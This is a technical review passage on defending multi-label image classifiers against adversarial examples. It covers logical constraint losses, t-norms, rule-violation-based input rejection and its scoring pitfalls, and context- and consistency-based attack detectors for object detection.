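The rules matter most when labels are missing. If every image had a complete set of correct labels, the labels would already follow the rules, and φ would add little information. Suppose an annotator has marked an image "cat" and left "animal" blank. The ordinary loss raises the cat score and has no direct effect on the animal score. Once the cat score reaches 0.95, the penalty cat × (1 − animal) falls by 0.95 for each unit increase in the animal score, so training raises the animal score too, much as the missing label would have.

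For a completely unlabelled image, the rules can make the scores consistent, but they cannot determine which consistent set of labels is correct. The model has to learn that from other images. Melacci and colleagues see unlabelled images as a way to shape the decision boundaries around the data, since the model must make consistent predictions wherever those images lie.

### Three datasets and their rules

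The experiments used three sets of photographs, each with a group of "main" classes that matter most. Only 30% of the training images had any labels.

ANIMALS has 5,808 training images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Its 33 classes are seven animals and 26 properties or broader groups, such as "hoofs", "swim" and "mammal". Only some images were annotated, and those kept a tenth of their yes-or-no labels, so about 3% of all labels were available for training. The rules come from a textbook example by Patrick Winston and lead from properties to animals, such as the rule that a black and white bird that swims but does not fly is a penguin. Another rule requires exactly one of the seven animals to be present.

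No rule requires an animal's properties to be predicted along with the animal. A model that predicts only "zebra", "bird" and "feathers" therefore satisfies the whole list. A set of correct rules may still permit combinations that any person would reject.

CIFAR-100 has 40,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 100 detailed classes and 20 broader ones. Each labelled image had all its labels. Each detailed class implies its broader class ("every trout is a fish"), and each broader class implies at least one of its five detailed classes. No image can belong to two classes at the same level.

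For ANIMALS, the team wrote "exactly one main class" as one long formula listing every permitted case. The same approach made training hard to balance on CIFAR-100, probably in part because of the product t-norm. If all 100 scores are 0.1, then "trout and none of the other 99" has a truth value of 0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.000003, and the gradient is also tiny. For CIFAR-100, the team instead used one rule requiring at least one class, plus a separate rule for each class that excludes the others.

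PASCAL-Part has 7,072 training images and 64 classes, of which 20 are objects and 44 are object parts. About 9% of the labels were available. Under the rules, a motorbike implies a wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle, and a handlebar implies a bicycle or motorbike. The rules require at least one main class per image but allow more than one, because an image can contain several objects.

The classifiers were versions of ResNet50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. In the simpler version, the team trained only a new last layer with one sigmoid output per class. In the fine-tuned version, they also adjusted the last convolutional layer. They trained both versions with and without the constraint loss. They also trained a third variant of the simpler version with a larger λ, which made its predictions more coherent but somewhat less accurate.

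### Results on clean images

The table gives the average constraint loss and F1 on unaltered test images. F1 measures classification quality by combining, for each class, the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model predicts. The F1 figures are averages over all classes, in percent.

| Model | φ, ANIMALS | φ, CIFAR-100 | φ, PASCAL-Part | F1, ANIMALS | F1, CIFAR-100 | F1, PASCAL-Part |
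|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.583 | 1.444 | 2.729 | 98.3 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
| Last layer, with rules | 0.213 | 1.041 | 1.742 | 98.6 | 55.1 | 70.0 |
| Last layer, larger λ | 0.200 | 0.727 | 0.739 | 98.1 | 53.1 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.375 | 0.960 | 2.448 | 98.6 | 59.3 | 69.1 |
| Fine-tuned, with rules | 0.090 | 0.445 | 0.843 | 99.2 | 64.0 | 71.0 |

For the fine-tuned model, adding the rules cut φ by 76% on ANIMALS, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 66% on PASCAL-Part. On ANIMALS, a λ of only 0.01 was enough. φ penalises indecisive scores as well as contradictions, so some of the drop may come from more decisive scores rather than fewer contradictions. The values can't be compared across datasets, because the number and type of rules differ.

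The gains in classification quality were smaller. F1 on ANIMALS was already above 98% without the rules, so there was little to improve, and the network had already learned from ImageNet images. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where F1 for the fine-tuned model rose from 59.3% to 64.0%. Its accuracy at picking the right class from the 100 detailed ones rose only from 60.5% to 61.6%. F1 counts a label as predicted only if its score passes 0.5, while this accuracy depends only on which score is highest. Much of the F1 gain may therefore come from pushing correct scores over the cut-off and from better predictions of the broader classes, rather than from recognising objects better.

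More coherent predictions were not always more accurate. On PASCAL-Part, a moderate λ raised the simpler model's F1 on the main classes from 73.8% to 75.9%. The larger λ reduced φ from 2.729 to 0.739 but lowered F1 to 69.5%.

### Satisfying a rule without learning it

The penalty allows a model to satisfy the rule "every cat is an animal" either by predicting "animal" whenever it predicts "cat" or by never predicting "cat". When the cat score is 0.9 and the animal score is 0.2, raising the animal score reduces the penalty at a rate of 0.9, and lowering the cat score reduces it at a rate of 0.8. Training does both at once unless the labels prevent it.

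In the four-rule example, a model that scores every class at zero satisfies all the rules except "at least one class holds". Melacci and colleagues recommend giving more weight to rules that make the model predict classes. In their experiments, the rule requiring a main class had a weight of 10, and most others had 1.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, argue that existing constraint losses tend to have this problem. To address it, they add trainable variables for the logical connectives, which represent how the model satisfies each rule, not just whether it does. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) considers the problem especially serious when the rules provide most of the supervision, as they do on ANIMALS. It also describes a second shortcut, in which the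 model satisfies the rules under an unintended interpretation, for example by calling every cat a vehicle.

However, lowering the premise is often the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues use the rule "all ravens are black". If a model labels an object as a raven but not as black, it has probably mistaken some other object for a raven, because most objects are not ravens. But this common case can dominate training. The researchers tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with labels for only 1% of the images. Their rules linked the digits to a new relation, "same", which holds when two images show the same digit. For example, one rule was that if two images both show a zero, they are the same.

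With the product t-norm, only 8% of the total gradient raised conclusions, and 72% of that was in the right direction, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The other 92% lowered premises and was right 99% of the time, but this was no better than guessing because nearly all the premises were false. Most of the useful information was therefore in the 8% that raised conclusions. Even so, accuracy rose from 95.2% without the rules to 96.5%.

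### The choice of t-norm

Other t-norms agree with the product when every score is 0 or 1, but give different penalties and gradients for scores in between. The table compares four versions of "cat implies animal", where p is the cat score and q is the animal score. The middle columns show how strongly each version pushes the two scores when p is 0.9 and q is 0.2.

| Version | Truth value | Penalty at p = 0.9, q = 0.2 | Push on cat | Push on animal | Penalty at p = 0.5, q = 0.6 |
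|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − p(1 − q) | 0.72 | down 0.8 | up 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Gödel | max(1 − p, q) | 0.80 | none | up 1 | 0.40 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − p + q, 1) | 0.70 | down 1 | up 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | q/p, or 1 if p ≤ q | 0.78 | down 0.25 | up 1.11 | 0 |

The Łukasiewicz and Goguen versions have no penalty once "animal" scores at least as high as "cat", which matches the strict test for a hierarchy violation, a direct comparison of the two scores. The product version has a penalty until the cat score reaches 0 or the animal score reaches 1. Van Krieken and colleagues see some value in this, because a model with scores near 0.5 probably still has something to learn. They are more critical of the Goguen version because, if "raven" scores 0.1 and "black" scores 0, it pushes "black" upwards with a strength of 10, even though the low raven score suggests there is probably no raven.

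In the MNIST test, the product version reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for Gödel, 94.9% for Łukasiewicz and 94.8% for Goguen. The last two were slightly less accurate than the model trained without rules, and one less common t-norm reduced accuracy to 77.7%. The product runs gave the rules ten times as much weight as the other runs did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the t-norm.

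The product t-norm has its own weakness, which is that it can give a small penalty for breaking a long rule. On ANIMALS, an animal is a giraffe if it is an ungulate, has long legs and a long neck, and is tawny with dark spots. Suppose the model scores each of these five properties at 0.6 and "giraffe" at 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, it predicts all five properties but not "giraffe", which breaks the rule. The penalty is only 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, the same as the total for the coherent cat prediction above.

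### Away from the training data

The constraint loss does not guarantee that the classifier follows the rules on images outside the training set, and Melacci and colleagues note that training may not reduce the loss to zero even on the training images. In the earlier two-pixel example, the second pixel was zero in every training image. Adding φ to the objective would not determine that pixel's weight, because φ is computed on the same images. An attacker who changes the second pixel could still move the scores for "cat" and "animal" independently.

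### Enforcing the rules at prediction time

A hard constraint guarantees coherent predictions for every input. One example is the final layer of Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's networks, which raises each parent's score to at least that of its subclasses. Training also passes through this layer, so the network learns with the correction in place. But the layer only raises parent scores and never lowers subclass scores. If a picture shows a motorbike and the network mistakenly gives "cat" a high score, the layer also raises the score of cat's parent class, which adds a second wrong label.

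*Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible method. A first network scores each label separately. A second network then estimates the probability of each label in a fixed order, given the first network's scores and the decisions on earlier labels. If the first label has a probability of 0.9 of being present, and the second then has a probability of 0.4 of being absent, the combination has a probability of 0.36. Checking every combination would take too long, so the system keeps only the few most probable partial combinations at each step.

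The system enforces the rules with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The solver checks each partial list, and the system drops any list that it cannot complete without breaking a rule. This method works with any logical rule about the labels, while the correction layer handles only certain kinds of "if–then" rules.

The team tested the method on 11 datasets with 6 to 174 labels. They counted a prediction as correct only if every label was right. Two datasets were too hard or too easy to separate the models. On eight of the other nine, the sequential model beat both the plain network and the correction layer, even without the solver. On the Arts dataset, for example, it reached 36.5%, compared with 20.9% and 22.2%.

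Adding the solver hardly changed accuracy, because the sequential model had already learned most of the rules from the labels. The plain network broke a rule in 10% to 20% of its predictions on four of the datasets, while the sequential model almost never did. On a dataset of songs with 174 labels, however, the sequential model broke a rule in 3.6% of cases, and only the solver could guarantee that no prediction broke a rule.

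Buleshnyi and colleagues also tried a soft penalty on unlabelled data, which lowered the probability of label combinations that broke a rule. When 30% of the training data was labelled, the same share as in Melacci and colleagues' experiments, the penalty reduced accuracy on nine of the 11 datasets, by up to four percentage points. When only 10% was labelled, accuracy on one dataset fell by 70 points. Buleshnyi and colleagues concluded that the rules help only when there is enough labelled data to start from.

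This conflicts with the gains that Melacci and colleagues found, but the experiments differed. Buleshnyi and colleagues used a different penalty and trained small networks from scratch on tables of data, often with very simple rules. Melacci and colleagues started with a network that could already recognise objects, so its first predictions on unlabelled images were probably much better. A rule that makes predictions consistent is more useful when most of them are right.

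Hard constraints also remove a possible warning sign, since an attack can no longer produce a visible contradiction. Checking the scores before the correction layer would not restore that sign in Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's network. The layer can copy the cat score to "animal", so the network need not learn a high animal score for cats, and its uncorrected scores may break the rule that cats are animals even on ordinary photographs. Melacci and colleagues prefer a soft penalty partly because it allows contradictions away from the training data, and their system uses those contradictions to decide when to reject an input.

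## Rejecting inputs whose predicted labels break the rules

After training, Melacci and colleagues reuse the constraint loss φ to spot suspicious inputs. Since training enforces the rules only on the training images, they take an unusually high φ as a sign that a new image comes from outside the data distribution. The system then rejects the image.

### The test and its threshold

The system rejects an image x if

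φ(x) > τ,

where φ(x) is the weighted sum of the rule penalties for that one image and τ is the rejection threshold. The team set τ with validation images, which come from the same source as the training images but played no part in enforcing the rules. Training images would have given a threshold that was too low, because training pushes φ down on those particular images. The chosen τ rejects about 10% of the validation images.

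The test adds little computation because it reuses the classifier's existing scores, whereas many detectors need a separate model of what ordinary images look like. The extra work grows roughly in proportion to the number of rules. The test also works on a classifier trained without the rules.

When attacks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 10% means that most rejected images are ordinary. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the test catches every attack, it rejects about 100 ordinary images for each attack, so only about 1% of the rejected images are attacks. A rejection on its own is therefore weak evidence of tampering, though this may be acceptable if a person can look at each rejected image.

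The inference also has a gap, because training does not make φ high away from the data. Whether φ rises depends on how the scores for related classes move together when an input changes.

### Three attacks on the toy classifier

Melacci and colleagues illustrate the test with three attacks on the cat-and-motorbike classifier:

- An attacker alters a motorbike so that the model labels it "cat". The animal score stays low, which breaks the rule that every cat is an animal.
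- An attacker alters an animal so that the model no longer labels it "animal". The altered input gets no label at all, which breaks the rule that at least one class holds.
- An attacker creates a fake cat that the model also labels "vehicle". If "animal" is absent, this breaks the rule about cats, and if it is present, it breaks the rule that no vehicle is an animal.

The fake cat shows how two rules can work together. If "cat" and "vehicle" both score 0.9 and "animal" scores a, the penalties for the two rules add up to 0.9(1 − a) + 0.9a, which equals 0.9 for any a. The attacker therefore cannot reduce the total penalty by changing the animal score alone and has to lower the vehicle score as well.

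Detection also depends on the shape of the decision regions. If each region fits tightly around its training data, a small step out of it usually leads to a gap where the model predicts no class, which breaks the "at least one class" rule and exposes the attack. Melacci and colleagues consider looser regions more likely, because common networks often give confident predictions far from their training data.

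All three attacks produce labels that contradict the rules. But an attacker who changed the motorbike's predicted labels to "cat" and "animal" would pass the test, even without knowing the rules, if raising the cat score happened to raise the animal score too.

### Pairing

Melacci and colleagues call this problem "pairing". To define it, they compare the average φ on the training data with the average φ on points spread evenly around the region where the data lie:

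ζ = |φ(around the data) − φ(on the data)|.

If ζ is close to zero, the classes are strongly paired and φ is about as low around the data as on it, so no threshold can separate points near the data from points on it.

A large ζ does not guarantee that the test will work, because ζ compares averages and an attacker needs only one point that passes. The surroundings could have a high φ overall and still contain pockets where the model's predicted labels are wrong but obey the rules. An attack that follows the gradient might find such a pocket even though evenly spread points would rarely land in one.

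Pairing was common on CIFAR-100, where the rules describe only a simple two-level hierarchy. Melacci and colleagues inspected the classifier and often found that an attacked image had high scores for both a wrong detailed class and the matching broader class. When a trout becomes a shark, the broader label need not change, since both are fish. Only four of the 99 wrong classes share the trout's broader class, but pairing can happen with the others too. For example, every rose in the training data is also labeled as a flower, so the network can use the same visual features for both labels. A change that raises the score for "rose" will then tend to raise the score for "flowers" as well.

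The rules for ANIMALS connect each animal to several properties that the network recognises separately. For example, a bird that is a good flier must be an albatross. If an attack changes the predicted label from "albatross" to "ostrich" but leaves the scores for "bird" and "good flier" high, the predictions break that rule. In one example from the paper, a black-box attack made this change from albatross to ostrich, and φ rose above τ and stayed there.

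The form of a rule also affects how easily an attack can satisfy it by accident. The PASCAL-Part rule for motorbikes requires only one of four parts, so a high score for any one of them satisfies it. A rule that required all four would be much harder to satisfy, but it would be false for many photographs, because part of the motorbike is often out of view.

Training a network to predict consistent labels is useful for ordinary classification, but it can leave the test fewer contradictions to detect. *Hierarchy-Consistent Learning and Adaptive Loss Balancing for Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification* (2025) builds the features of each parent class from those of its child classes, so that predictions at different levels agree. If an attack makes such a network detect a cat, the features for "mammal" are likely to change too. If a hard constraint forces the predicted labels to obey the rules,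 there are no contradictions to detect.

### Hiding some of the classes

The test can also protect a classifier that appears to give only one label. Melacci and colleagues divide the classes into main classes, which exclude one another, and auxiliary classes, which appear in the rules. The user sees only the winning main class. The system computes the auxiliary scores internally and uses them to calculate φ.

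On ANIMALS, for example, the user would see "zebra", while the system also checked hidden scores for "hoofs", "black stripes" and 24 other classes. An attacker who sees only the seven animals may not realise that the other scores exist. This version takes more work because the developer has to label data and train the model for classes that the user doesn't need. It does not suit PASCAL-Part, where one photograph can contain several main classes.

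The hidden classes also allow a comparison with defences and attacks designed for single-label models. Melacci and colleagues chose Neural Rejection, a defence that Melis and colleagues proposed in 2017. It replaces the last layer of the network with a support vector machine, which compares the features of a new image, z, with those of stored training images, zᵢ. The score for each class has the form

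Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b,

where training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Far from all the stored images, every exponential term is close to zero. The system rejects an image if its highest class score is below a threshold. Neural Rejection therefore tests for distance from the training data directly, although it measures distance between features rather than pixels.

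### Results against attackers who do not use the rules

For the black-box tests, Melacci and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture and trained a substitute on a different sample of the data. They attacked the substitute with their own method, the multi-label knowledge-driven adversarial attack (MKA), after switching off the part that uses the rules.

The table gives the percentage of images handled correctly under attack, with the percentage for clean images in brackets. The L₂ budget was 0.5 on ANIMALS and 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Rejecting an attacked image counts as correct, and rejecting a clean one counts as an error.

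| Defence | ANIMALS, last layer only | ANIMALS, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, last layer only | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 (99.0) | 51.2 (98.6) | 23.1 (51.0) | 48.4 (59.4) |
| Training with rules | 47.7 (99.3) | 76.7 (99.1) | 32.3 (52.9) | 51.6 (60.0) |
| Rule-based rejection | 85.6 (91.8) | 88.9 (92.7) | 27.6 (48.1) | 55.1 (57.4) |
| Both | 91.2 (92.3) | 98.3 (93.2) | 40.7 (49.4) | 60.2 (56.7) |
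| Neural Rejection | 98.0 (99.2) | 91.0 (98.6) | 49.0 (49.0) | 58.0 (59.7) |

Training with rules and rejecting incoherent predictions each helped in all four settings, and combining them helped most. For the fine-tuned models, the combination beat Neural Rejection by 7.3 points on ANIMALS and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. When the team trained only the last layer, Neural Rejection did better, by 6.8 points on ANIMALS and 8.3 on CIFAR-100.

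However, the team applied Neural Rejection only to models trained without the rules. When both detectors protected the same model, Neural Rejection did better in all four columns. The combined defence's lead on the fine-tuned models therefore depends on training with the rules, which might have helped Neural Rejection too.

Part of the training benefit may also be specific to black-box attacks. Under these attacks, training with rules raised the fine-tuned model's score on ANIMALS from 51.2% to 76.7%, but the gain was only about six points when the attacker had full access. A model trained with rules probably differs more from the attacker's substitute model, so attacks built on the substitute transfer less well.

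Another black-box test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on single-label classifiers. One of them, APGD-CE, adapts its step size and restarts several times, and it was sometimes stronger than MKA. On ANIMALS, it reduced the combined defence to 56.0% when only the last layer was trained, compared with 91.2% under MKA. It reduced the fine-tuned version to 82.2%.

APGD-CE did not use the class rules, yet many of its images had a low φ. When the team plotted φ against the classification loss, they found that almost none of the attacked images with a low φ had a moderate loss, but some had a very high loss. This is probably because φ also penalises scores near 0.5. An attack that stops halfway leaves several scores in that range and is rejected. A stronger attack can push the scores all the way to those of another animal, where they may satisfy the rules again.

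### Does a high φ mean an unusual image?

The CIFAR-100 budget, an L₂ change of 0.03, is extremely small. Spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, it would change each by about a seventh of one step on the 255-step brightness scale, and saving the image in an ordinary file would round this away. Real attacks concentrate the change more, but the altered image is still very close to the original photograph and probably well within normal camera noise.

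An image can therefore exceed the threshold without being far from the data in the ordinary sense. In these cases φ seems to depend more on the direction of the change than on its size. Melacci and colleagues compare attacked images only with clean ones. It would be useful to compare them also with images changed by random noise of the same size. If noise left φ almost unchanged while an attack raised it, the test would be detecting adversarial changes rather than images from outside the distribution.

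### How the scores count rejections

In the table, the ANIMALS model with rule-based rejection and only the last layer trained scored 91.8% on clean images and 100% under FAB-T, an attack computed directly on that model. The score rose under attack because the scoring rule counts a rejection as wrong on clean images but correct under attack. A system that rejected every input would therefore score 0% on clean images and 100% under attack.

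It is common to treat every rejected attack as properly handled. The reasoning is that the attacker wanted a wrong label and did not get one. Sotgiu, one of Melacci's co-authors, states this convention explicitly in the thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023). *GAT* (2019), which trains detectors on adversarial examples, also follows it.

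Counting rejections as correct under attack can raise the score even when the attack fails completely. Square, another AutoAttack method, changes images by random search. When the team transferred its images to the undefended fine-tuned CIFAR-100 model, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 59.4% on clean images. With rule-based rejection, the score was 57.4% on clean images and 66.2% under attack. The model probably rejected about 9% of the images in each case, but those rejections counted as errors on clean images and as correct under attack.

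Neural Rejection gained only three points in the same test, which suggests that it rejected fewer clean images. It classified at least 98.6% of clean ANIMALS images correctly, so it rejected at most 1.4% of them. The two defences therefore ran at different false-alarm rates, which favoured the stricter one under attack. Sotgiu's later experiments with Neural Rejection and related detectors avoid this problem by setting every threshold to reject 10% of clean images.

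The scoring rule may also help explain why the detectors in Sotgiu's experiments scored higher under very small attacks than on clean images. A detector that rejects 10% of clean images would gain up to 10 points from the change in scoring between clean and attacked images alone. Sotgiu instead attributes the higher scores to altered images landing far from the training data.

FAB-T is a special case because it looks for the nearest point at which the model changes its answer, where two main classes have almost equal scores. Suppose both score 0.5 and the other five animals score zero. The truth value of "exactly one main class" is then 1 − (1 − 0.25)², or 0.44, which gives a penalty of 0.56. This rule has a weight of 10, so it adds 5.6 to φ, compared with an average total of 0.58 for this model on clean images. A tie at any other score would add more. The perfect result against FAB-T may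 therefore be weak evidence that rules such as "zebras have hoofs" are useful. A simple check that the winning class has a clear lead might have caught the same images.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter measure from earlier work that covers both clean and altered images. An image counts as a success only if the model accepts and correctly labels the clean version, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. A system that rejects everything scores zero on this measure, and no system can score higher than its clean accuracy.

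The published percentages put limits on this combined score for a single attack. The fine-tuned ANIMALS model with both defences scores 98.3% under MKA and 93.2% on clean images, so its combined score is between 91.5% and 93.2%. Neural Rejection's is between 89.6% and 91.0%. The rule-based system still leads, but by 0.5 to 3.6 points rather than the 7.3 points under MKA alone. On CIFAR-100, its combined score is at most 56.7% and Neural Rejection's is at most 58.0%, so Neural Rejection may be ahead.

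### What a rejection costs

Rejection lowered the clean accuracy of the fine-tuned, rule-trained model from 99.1% to 93.2% on ANIMALS and from 60.0% to 56.7% on CIFAR-100. On ANIMALS, the model made errors on only 0.9% of clean images, so it would have correctly labelled nearly all the images it rejected. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, if it rejected about 10% of the images, the 3.3-point loss means it would have mislabelled roughly two-thirds of them anyway. The test therefore also filters out ordinary mistakes there, although the accuracy score does not reflect this.

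Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting an attacked input also has a drawback. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, it may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to step in. Their example is CCAT, a defence that rejected only 1.82% of clean handwritten digits and scored 75.50% on the combined measure. But for 99.30% of the test digits, some change no larger than a twentieth of the attack budget made CCAT reject the digit. An attacker could therefore disable the system on almost any digit with a tiny change.

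To account for this, Chen and colleagues charge more for rejecting a small change than a large one. One of their cost functions is

(1 − r/ε)ᵗ,

where r is the size of the change, ε is the budget, and t controls how quickly the cost falls. With t = 1, rejecting an image altered by a quarter of the budget costs 0.75, while a wrong label always costs 1. The attacker may choose whichever outcome is worse for the system.

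Melacci and colleagues did not test an attacker who wants the input to be rejected. Such an attacker would change the image to maximise φ, which is probably easier than producing a wrong label that satisfies the rules.

### Missing rules, wrong rules and other thresholds

Real rule lists are often incomplete. To test the effect, Melacci and colleagues removed the ANIMALS rules that mention "mammal", those that mention "bird", or both groups. Removing both left four of the 16 if–then rules. Under black-box MKA with a budget of 0.5, longer lists gave better results, but even the shortest did better than no rejection. The shortest list still contained the heavily weighted rule that exactly one main class holds. A test with that rule alone would have shown how much the facts about animals contribute.

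The team then introduced errors in three ways:

- They altered four existing rules, so that feathers implied "mammal", for example.
- They added four false rules, such as "anything that flies is a mammal".
- They weakened four rules, so that an animal with a zebra's features could be a zebra or a tiger.

Rejection still helped considerably in all three cases, though slightly less than with correct rules. Melacci and colleagues explain that φ adds up the violations of all the rules, so the correct ones partly compensate for the wrong ones. The threshold probably also helps, because if ordinary images often break a false rule, they raise φ on the validation set, which raises τ.

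The weakened rules did the most damage, even though they are still true of every zebra. An attack that changes a zebra's label to tiger no longer breaks them, and all four concerned the main classes that the attack targets. With any of the faulty lists, rejection worked better on a model trained without the rules than on one trained with the faulty rules.

The team also varied τ from 1/100,000 to 100,000 times its chosen value. Very low thresholds rejected many clean images, and very high ones let the attacks through. The value chosen from the validation images was a reasonable compromise, and finding it required no attacked images.

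A single threshold on the total treats a unit of penalty the same way whichever rule it comes from, apart from weights that someone has set by hand. Melacci and colleagues suggest giving each rule its own threshold, with lower ones for more important rules. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) learns the weights from ordinary data instead. In a Markov logic network, the probability of a set of labels is proportional to

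exp(Σₕ wₕ sₕ),

where sₕ is 1 if the labels satisfy rule h and 0 if they break it, and wₕ is the learned weight. Breaking a rule that ordinary data almost always satisfy lowers the probability a lot, while breaking a less reliable rule lowers it only slightly. The paper adopts this approach because rejecting every input that breaks even one rule is too strict for many real applications.

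## Learned co-occurrence and reasoning layers as alternatives to hand-written rules

The rejection test of Melacci and colleagues depends on hand-written rules, and it misses any attack whose labels satisfy them. Other systems get their knowledge of how labels relate in different ways. Some learn from ordinary photographs which objects appear together. Others check a classifier against simpler models of shape or colour, or recognise an object's attributes first and work out its class from those.

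### Learned context

A stop sign usually stands near a crossing or a street-name plate. If an attack makes a model label the sign "speed limit", the new label breaks no strict rule but fits the scene poorly. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses such mismatches to detect attacks. Its detector works with Faster R-CNN, which proposes image regions that may contain objects and then labels each one.

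The detector uses a recurrent network to update each region's features with information from all the other regions and the scene as a whole. The region's original features and the internal values that controlled the update form its "context profile". Each object class has its own autoencoder, trained to compress and rebuild the profiles of that class. The detector passes a region's profile to the autoencoder for the class that Faster R-CNN predicted. If the region shows a stop sign but the prediction is "speed limit", the speed-limit autoencoder should rebuild the profile badly. The detector flags any region whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

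Papers on such detectors usually report ROC-AUC, which does not depend on one choice of threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean inputs flagged at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

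Li and colleagues tested digital noise and simulated stickers on two photograph collections, PASCAL VOC and COCO. The attacks changed an object's label, hid an object, or made the model detect one that was not there. The AUC was above 0.95 in nine of the twelve combinations, and the lowest was 0.869.

Much of this success may come from appearance rather than context. When the autoencoders received only each region's own features, the AUC still ranged from 0.810 to 0.976. Those features carry some information about the surroundings, because neurons deep in the network respond to a large part of the image. But a simpler check that used only the usual combinations of objects had an AUC of 0.546 to 0.810 on changed labels.

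A detector with a high AUC can also miss many attacks when false alarms must be rare. On 1,000 altered stop signs, the full detector caught 93% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but 54% at a rate of 0.1%. The explicit context values helped most at the lower rate, where the detector caught only 33% without them. If one region in 1,000 were under attack, about a third of the flagged regions would be real attacks at the lower rate, compared with fewer than one in 100 at the higher rate. These false-alarm rates are per region, and Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions per image, so the share of clean images with at least one false alarm would be higher.

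The detector can also flag the wrong object. In one image, the attack changed the label of a horse, and the detector flagged the untouched person beside it because the person's context had changed. The team observed this only rarely.

### Describing the scene to a language model

The autoencoders need access to Faster R-CNN's internals. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses only the object detector's output, so its method also works with other detectors. It divides the image into a three-by-three grid and represents each detected object as a "word" that combines its label with its grid cell, so that an image becomes a short sentence. The 20 classes of PASCAL VOC give a vocabulary of 180 words.

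A language model learns to fill in a missing word by training on the correct labels of ordinary images. At test time, the system hides each object's label in turn and measures the language model's confidence in that label. The lowest confidence is the image's score, and a low score suggests an attack.

The table gives the AUC for attacks on Faster R-CNN. Feature squeezing, the comparison method, checks whether predictions change when the image has fewer colours and less fine detail. It does not use context.

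| Images and method | Changed label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, autoencoders | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| PASCAL VOC, language model | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| PASCAL VOC, feature squeezing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| COCO, language model | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, feature squeezing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Across these tests and similar ones on another object detector, YOLO, the language model's AUC was above 0.72 in ten of twelve cases. The two exceptions were attacks that hid objects in COCO images, where it did little better than guessing. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average, so the scene usually still makes sense after one disappears. The team left out images with a single object, which give the language model no context.

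The method also misses errors that fit the scene, such as a bus misclassified as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm, since a self-driving car would avoid hitting either. Their argument is less convincing when an attack hides an object, because a pedestrian on a busy street can go undetected without making the remaining labels look odd.

Learned context can also cause false alarms, because patterns such as "stop signs stand near crossings" have many exceptions, unlike rules such as "every cat is an animal". Since one unexpected object is enough to lower the score, a real photograph of a horse in a living room could look as suspicious as an attack. Learned context comes closer than hand-written rules to measuring likelihood under the data distribution, but only for combinations of labels, not for pixels. Attackers have also evaded context checks by choosing false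 labels that fit the scene.

### Comparing two models of the same scene

Rare scenes should cause fewer problems for a system that compares two models' outputs for the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares an object detector, which draws boxes, with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object. Two detections match if they have the same label and the area they share is a large enough fraction of the total area they cover, for example 50%.

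If the models find N₁ and N₂ objects and M of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N₁ and M/N₂, which simplifies to

C = 2M/(N₁ + N₂).

With ten boxes, eight outlines and seven matches, C is 14/18, or 0.78. The system flags the image if C is below a threshold.

The August 2026 paper tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, most were above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. The best pairs had similar architectures. An attack on one model usually damaged a similar one too, but produced different false objects in each. When the architectures differed, the second model often kept working, so more of the two models' detections still matched. Attacks with smaller budgets were harder to detect.

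Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the check. The attacker tried to fool both models while making their outputs agree, which raised C from about 0.1 to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images. The AUC was still 0.95 at the strongest agreement setting they report.

These attacks ruined nearly all of both models' predictions, which makes them much easier to detect than an attack that removes one object. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects, and an attack removes one pedestrian from only the boxes. C falls from 1 to 38/39, or about 0.97. If the attack removes the pedestrian from both outputs, C stays at 1. The team reports that the system detected a physical patch designed to make a model miss traffic signs, but the formula gives little weight to any single object in a crowded street.

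### Weighing several models against each other

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, by Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), goes further with KEMLP, a system designed to correct the prediction. KEMLP combines a main classifier with auxiliary models that recognise simpler features, such as the colour, shape or content of a road sign. Two kinds of rule connect their outputs to the final prediction. A permissive rule has the form "if the auxiliary model detects this feature, the sign is a stop sign". A preventive rule has the form "if the sign is a stop sign, the auxiliary model must detect this feature", such as an octagonal shape.

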